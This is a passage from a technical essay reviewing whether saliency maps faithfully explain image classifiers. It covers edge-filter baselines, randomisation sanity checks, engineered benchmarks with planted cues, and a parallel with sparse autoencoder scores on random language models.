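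The maps themselves may explain some of this hesitation. For tagged images, Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps of reliant and normal networks with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The SSIM scores, for a bone-age task and a dog-breed task, were:

| Method | Bone age, relies on tag | Bone age, ignores tag | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
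| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, these scores barely distinguish networks that rely on the tag from networks that ignore it. Guided backpropagation has the highest scores for both kinds, so its high scores for reliant networks don't make it the best detector. Shared dark areas probably raise all the scores, so comparing columns is more informative than looking at absolute levels.

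When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, maps from networks that relied on the blur matched the ideal map poorly, with scores from 0.13 to 0.35. We would expect this from maps that follow edges, since blurring removes edges. It could also be harder for any method to mark a cue that covers a large area.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. The two conclusions are compatible if the maps contain information about the cue that people can't pick out by looking.

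### Do the maps help people do anything?

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, 2021) tested whether saliency maps help people classify images together with an AI. On ImageNet, the maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. On the harder task of distinguishing dog breeds, the maps made the human-AI teams less accurate than the AI alone. The automatic scores that researchers use to rank saliency methods also correlated poorly with the teams' performance, so a map that does well in a deletion test may still be of little use to a person.

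*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation improved participants' understanding of a classifier but were of limited use for predicting how it would label new images.

Newer studies still ask people to judge how maps look. In a study by Bhusal and colleagues, graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision each rated 60 gradient maps, shown with their images, for sufficiency and trust. They didn't know which network had produced each map. This removed one source of bias, but nobody can tell from a single map whether it reflects the model's decision, so a clean edge map might have received high ratings for both.

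None of these studies tested that possibility by showing people an edge map as if it were an explanation. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) assigned 90 participants to three display styles, but it also varied only the style, not whether a model had produced the map. The 2020 study came closest with its randomised final layer, but participants could tell from the wrong predictions that the network was faulty. A better test would keep the correct label on the screen and replace the saliency map with an edge map for half of the participants. Comparing how convincing the two groups found their maps would directly measure how much of a heatmap's persuasive power comes from the photograph.

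### When looking did work

Inspecting heatmaps has exposed real faults. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, describes the most famous case. Its title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The researchers made heatmaps for a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. In some pictures of horses, the map highlighted a line of text in the corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a car, the classifier called the car a horse.

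Another example is a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained on wolves in snow and huskies without snow. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* recounts that participants trusted the classifier less after seeing explanations that pointed to the snow. Zeiler and Fergus had made a similar discovery in 2013. One feature map in their network responded to nine image patches that seemed to have little in common, but the DeconvNet pictures showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

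In each case the evidence was somewhere no viewer expected. People did not already believe that a horse classifier reads text, so confirmation bias made them less likely to accept that explanation. The dark parts of the map also mattered, because an edge filter would have highlighted both the tag and the horse. The edges in the photograph don't easily explain a bright tag next to a dark horse.

The horse example is convincing mainly because the researchers then edited the images. The heatmap suggested where to look, and removing and pasting the tag showed that the classifier relied on it. The heatmap alone would not have shown this, because the dog-breed scores for tagged images suggest that a heatmap could easily highlight a tag the classifier doesn't rely on.

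Published successes also leave out the faults nobody noticed. If a fifth of the horse photographs contain the tag, a person who inspects $n$ of them at random misses it with probability $0.8^n$, which is 33% for five photographs and 1% for twenty. If only one in a hundred contains the tag, the chance of missing it in twenty photographs is 82%. Lapuschkin and colleagues reduced this problem by using software to group a whole dataset's heatmaps by similarity, so that a person could check a few examples from each group.

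## What if the model really uses the edges?

A classifier that recognises cups by their outlines should have a saliency map full of outlines. An MNIST image contains only the strokes of a digit, so a faithful map for any competent digit classifier will look like the digit, and two quite different classifiers can rightly have nearly the same map. Trained networks can also use contours readily because their early filters detect edges. Zheng and colleagues' interpretation of guided backpropagation as a picture of the information the network used is related to this defence. On this view, a map isn't suspect just because it looks like an edge map or stays the same when the model changes.

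### The objection to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) criticised the 2018 experiments on this ground in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their simplest example is MNIST. Even an untrained network can represent a digit reasonably well, so its map may highlight the digit, as the trained network's map should. The two maps then agree, and we learn nothing about the saliency method. They suspect something similar happens on ImageNet, where photographs tend to contain one centred object that matches the label.

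They express the problem as a causal graph. Let $T$ be the task (a distribution of images and labels), $X$ the image, $M$ the choice between a trained and a random model, and $S$ the saliency map. The map depends on the model and the image, and the task influences both the trained model and the images:

$$M \to S, \qquad X \to S, \qquad T \to M, \qquad T \to X$$

The path $M \leftarrow T \to X \to S$ connects the model to the map without being an effect of the model on the map. Causal inference calls this a back-door path, and a standard way to close it is to compare within each task and then average:

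$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the model trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is the random one. If the sum includes only natural tasks, such as ordinary digit recognition, this is the test that Adebayo and colleagues ran.

I think "confounding" is slightly the wrong word for this, or at least the graph doesn't establish it.

The 2018 experiments held the image $X$ fixed, which already blocks the path. But the formula does show that the effect of swapping the model depends on the task, and the effect may be small for MNIST and ImageNet. That is still a fair complaint, because swapping the model is a poor way to test a saliency method when the swap has little effect.

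Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which an untrained network's map should differ from the correct one:

- They deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from damaged ones. On whole digits, its guided backpropagation map differed clearly from a random network's.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. Each network's maps highlighted the object that determined its label.
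- They joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and took the label from whichever photograph belonged to a chosen group of five classes. After fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy and its maps covered only the espresso. Maps from a random network, and from the same network before fine-tuning, covered both photographs.

On these tasks, guided backpropagation passes the test it failed in 2018, and the plain gradient passes again. Yona and Greenfeld tested only these two methods, so the 2018 verdicts on the others are unchanged. They also left out the version of the test with shuffled labels, and they compared the maps by eye.

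### Where the objection stops

The objection weakens the inference that a method ignores the model if it produces similar maps for two different models. It is strongest when both models could legitimately rely on the same pixels, as two trained digit classifiers might.

The argument that the model really uses the edges is much weaker for maps that persist when all the weights are random. A random VGG-16 has no useful evidence about cats, yet guided backpropagation still redraws the whole photograph, including the background. Different logits of a random network respond to different patterns, but Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation gives about the same map for every logit in their random network. This counts against the reply that the map shows what the random network computes. The choice of task can't explain the result, because the proof doesn't involve a task.

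The new experiments also don't test the more damaging part of the 2018 result, that guided backpropagation barely responds to the upper layers. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with fully random ones, so the maps could differ because of the lower layers alone. The comparison with the ResNet-18 before fine-tuning is more informative, but it doesn't show which layers caused the maps to differ.

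Their revised test is also very easy to pass. A method needs to respond to the model on only some of the tasks, and almost any method except a true edge detector will do that. Yona and Greenfeld accept this and conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between existing methods. They suggest using engineered tasks to compare methods for a particular purpose.

### A mark in the corner

The engineered tasks work because they put the deciding evidence and the eye-catching object in different places. The hospital tag in the corner of a scan is one example, and *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) starts from a version of it.

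The same thing can happen with a photograph of a bird. Suppose the image has 64×64 pixels, with a white 5×5 mark near one corner. The mark has brightness 1, the bird covers 1,000 pixels at brightness 0.8, and the other 3,071 pixels have brightness 0.2. The classifier is linear, with a weight of 1 on each pixel of the mark and a small leftover weight, randomly +0.05 or −0.05, on every other pixel. The mark adds 25 to the logit. The leftover weights mostly cancel, so the rest of the picture typically changes the logit by only about 1.4, and the mark determines the label.

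For the edge filter, suppose the bird's outline is 160 pixels long and the bird has no internal detail. The total edge strength of each object is then roughly the length of its outline times the jump in brightness. The table gives the share of each map's total absolute score that falls on the mark and on the bird:

| Map | White mark decides | Black mark decides | Bird decides, white mark present |
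|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | mark 100%, bird 0% | mark 100%, bird 0% | mark 0%, bird 100% |
| Edge filter | mark 14%, bird 86% | mark 4%, bird 96% | mark 14%, bird 86% |
| Gradient × input | mark 26%, bird 42% | mark 0%, bird 57% | mark 0%, bird 96% |

(In the middle column the mark's weights are −1, so a black mark raises the logit by 5 compared with plain background. In the last column the bird's pixels have a weight of 1 and all the others have leftover weights.)

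The edge filter gives the same map for the mark classifier and the bird classifier. Gradient × input gives different maps, but it still puts more of its score on the bird than on the mark when the white mark determines the output, and it misses the black mark.

Capping the scores for display could make this worse. Each pixel of the white mark scores 1 and each pixel of the bird only 0.04, so an uncapped heatmap would show little but the mark. Smilkov and colleagues suggested capping scores at the 99th percentile, which here affects the top 41 pixels. The mark has only 25 pixels, so the cap falls to 0.04 and the bird looks as bright as the mark.

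### Forcing a network to use the mark

We don't know what a real network's weights mean, so an experimenter needs another way to make sure that the network's output depends on the mark. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels by coin toss, so that nothing in the original photographs predicted the label. Then they altered only the images with a positive new label, by adding a watermark, blurring part of the image, or changing its brightness, hue or noise. A network could now do better than chance only by detecting the alteration.

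Of 100 such networks trained, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy on test images. For these networks, nearly all of a map's score should fall in the region where alterations occur. The best of five methods was SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide credit among parts of the image. On average, it put 69% of its score in that region, which covered 40% of the image. A random map would put 40% there, so SHAP clearly did better than chance, but nearly a third of its score still fell in places that had nothing to do with the label.

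The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent. A network can legitimately answer "negative" because a corner is empty, so Zhou and colleagues score the same region whether or not the image contains the alteration. An edge filter would leave an empty corner dark, so images without the watermark are an especially good test of whether a map does more than trace contours. Unfortunately, the experiments included neither an edge filter nor guided backpropagation.

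Zhou and colleagues also found a problem with an earlier dataset of this kind, the 2020 photographs in which birds always appeared against one background and dogs against another. A network trained on these photographs could classify them with high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone, or both. A map that highlights the animal isn't necessarily wrong, because the network has learned to use the animal.

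Coin-toss labels avoid this ambiguity but are less realistic. If the labels agree with the species 80% of the time, a network may use both the bird and the watermark, so no single map is correct. Under the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing credit, the only requirement is then that the altered region get at least 70% of the credit when the network is nearly perfect. An explanation method that does well with coin-toss labels may therefore still do poorly on a network that combines several cues. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers try their explanation method on a network that must use a known cue before trusting it on the real one.

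### Letters and boxes

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) drew every image from scratch. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black 64×64-pixel images with up to three white objects at random positions: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. They trained networks to follow seven rules, and tested each network on every combination of objects to verify that it had learned its rule.

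Under one simple rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise, regardless of the letter. Every method still put less of its score on the box when the image also contained a letter. This can't be the feature leakage seen in BlockMNIST, because the letter carries no information about the label in any training image. The input-structure confound fits better, since methods that multiply by the image or follow contours will pick up a white letter on a black background.

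Kim and colleagues count a map as successful if more than half of its total score falls on the objects that decide the label. For the simple rules, most of the 15 methods met this threshold on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation did not.

The methods did worse on rules that combine objects. In one such rule, the two boxes decide the label whenever the large box is present, and the letter decides it otherwise. For images with a large box and the letter B but no small box, the map should highlight the large box. Of the 15 methods, 13 scored lowest on this combination, and most of them highlighted the letter more than the box. Leakage is a plausible explanation here, because the letter decides the label in other images. We can tell from the benchmark that the map is wrong, but not which of the two causes is responsible.

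The integrated gradients maps are the most worrying for a user. They highlighted essentially every object in the image whichever rule the network followed, so nobody could have used them to work out the rule. With a black baseline, the method has to assign zero attribution to the background, so only the objects can be highlighted.

SMERF's simplicity limits it in two ways. Its white shapes on black backgrounds are nearly ideal for an edge filter, so it may exaggerate the confound compared with photographs. But when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the scores fell further, and in the worst cases every method scored far below one half even for the simple rules. The scoring also has no good way to credit a network for using the absence of an object. If the answer is 0 because there is no large box, the benchmark has no object for the saliency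 map to highlight.

### Same images, different labels

An experimenter can also keep the image fixed and change the task the network is trained on. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. This produced 100,000 images covering every combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The edges in an image are the same for both networks, so any difference between their maps of that image must come from the networks.

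The networks did rely on different parts of the image. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, when the experimenters removed the objects. The scene network's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 9.8% when they replaced the scenes with grey, but rose slightly, to 95.5%, when they removed the objects.

A good method should therefore give the dog a much higher score for the object network than for the scene network. Grad-CAM showed the largest contrast among the heatmap methods. In a related experiment, Yang and Kim varied how many scene classes contained a dog, which changed how much the dog helped identify the scene. The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, and the dog's edges were always visible.

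They also adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the network's logits were almost the same with and without it. In one example the logits changed by 0.2, compared with an overall size of 31.9. Most methods still gave the dog's region a much higher score in over 80% of the images. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions.

These results seem to conflict with the digit-and-shape experiment, where guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network. One possible reason is that Yang and Kim started from a network already trained on ImageNet, whose early filters would pass a dog's edges whatever the later layers did with them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the espresso experiment also started from a pretrained network. Another difference is that one paper judged the maps by average scores over many images, while the other inspected examples.

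Zhou and colleagues argue that a network may ignore an object even if it is correlated with the label, since the scene alone is enough to predict the label. Yang and Kim's measurements partly answer this objection. When dogs appeared in only one scene class, removing the dog cut accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%, so the network was using it. When dogs appeared in seven, eight or nine of the ten classes, removing them did not reduce accuracy, and when they appeared in all ten, accuracy fell by only two percentage points. These figures are averages, so they don't show how much the dog mattered in any particular image. The benchmark also tests only whether a map assigns too much importance to something, so it can't show whether the map has missed something important.

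### Two classes, or a baseline

Training a second network takes a lot of computation, but a user with one trained classifier can run a partial version of the same control by making maps for two classes of the same image. For example, Khakzar and colleagues clearly distinguished Grad-CAM from guided backpropagation by comparing two outputs.

The choice of classes to compare matters, because "husky" and "wolf" may both depend on the same face, in which case similar maps are correct. A photograph with a cat on one side and a dog on the other is a better test. Subtracting the "wolf" map from the "husky" map changes the question from why the network gave "husky" a high score to why it preferred "husky" to "wolf". Suppose the ears score 5 for both classes, while the tail scores 4 for "husky" and 1 for "wolf". The difference is 0 for the ears and 3 for the tail, so the ears disappear from the map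 even though both logits depend on them.

The easiest control is to report a model-free baseline's score next to the map's, as Hooker and colleagues did with the Sobel filter. The baseline can change how we interpret a result. For example, SHAP scored 69%, but a random map would score 40%, so SHAP achieved about half of the possible improvement over random.

Subtracting an edge map from the saliency map itself is much riskier. In the example with the white mark, subtracting the edge filter's shares from those of the faithful map leaves 86% on the mark and −86% on the bird, so the bird looks like strong evidence against the label even though the classifier ignores it. If a classifier really used only outlines, the subtraction would leave a blank map, erasing the evidence that it used them. Reporting the edge filter as a baseline avoids this problem, but a tie with the filter is still ambiguous,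 because it could mean that the method copied the edges or that the network used them.

### The same problem in language models

There is a close parallel in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Another language model then describes each feature, and the description is scored on how well it predicts which text activates the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on Pythia language models with random weights and often got scores close to those from trained ones. A likely reason is that a random network still represents the same word in a similar way each time, so a feature can respond to "trainers" or "papers" even if the model has learned nothing. When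 they replaced the word representations with fresh noise at every occurrence, the scores fell to about chance. In later layers, the trained models' features did respond to a wider range of words than the random models' features. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are insufficient, but they don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing. They also note that earlier work on a one-layer model did separate trained from random weights.

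*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but held the autoencoder's feature directions close to their random starting values. This autoencoder's interpretability score was 0.87, against 0.90 for a normal one. Its directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees, however, which allowed a fair amount of learning, and autoencoders with completely fixed directions were clearly worse at reconstructing the activity (0.58 against 0.85). *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high scores on a random GPT-2, but the features did not recur when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, which suggests checking for repeatability as well. The nearest equivalent to an edge filter is a rule in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) that never uses a feature's description.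 It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on the scoring task, while the language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838. As with edge maps, this doesn't prove that the descriptions are wrong, and the paper does not find that published rankings of features are mistaken.
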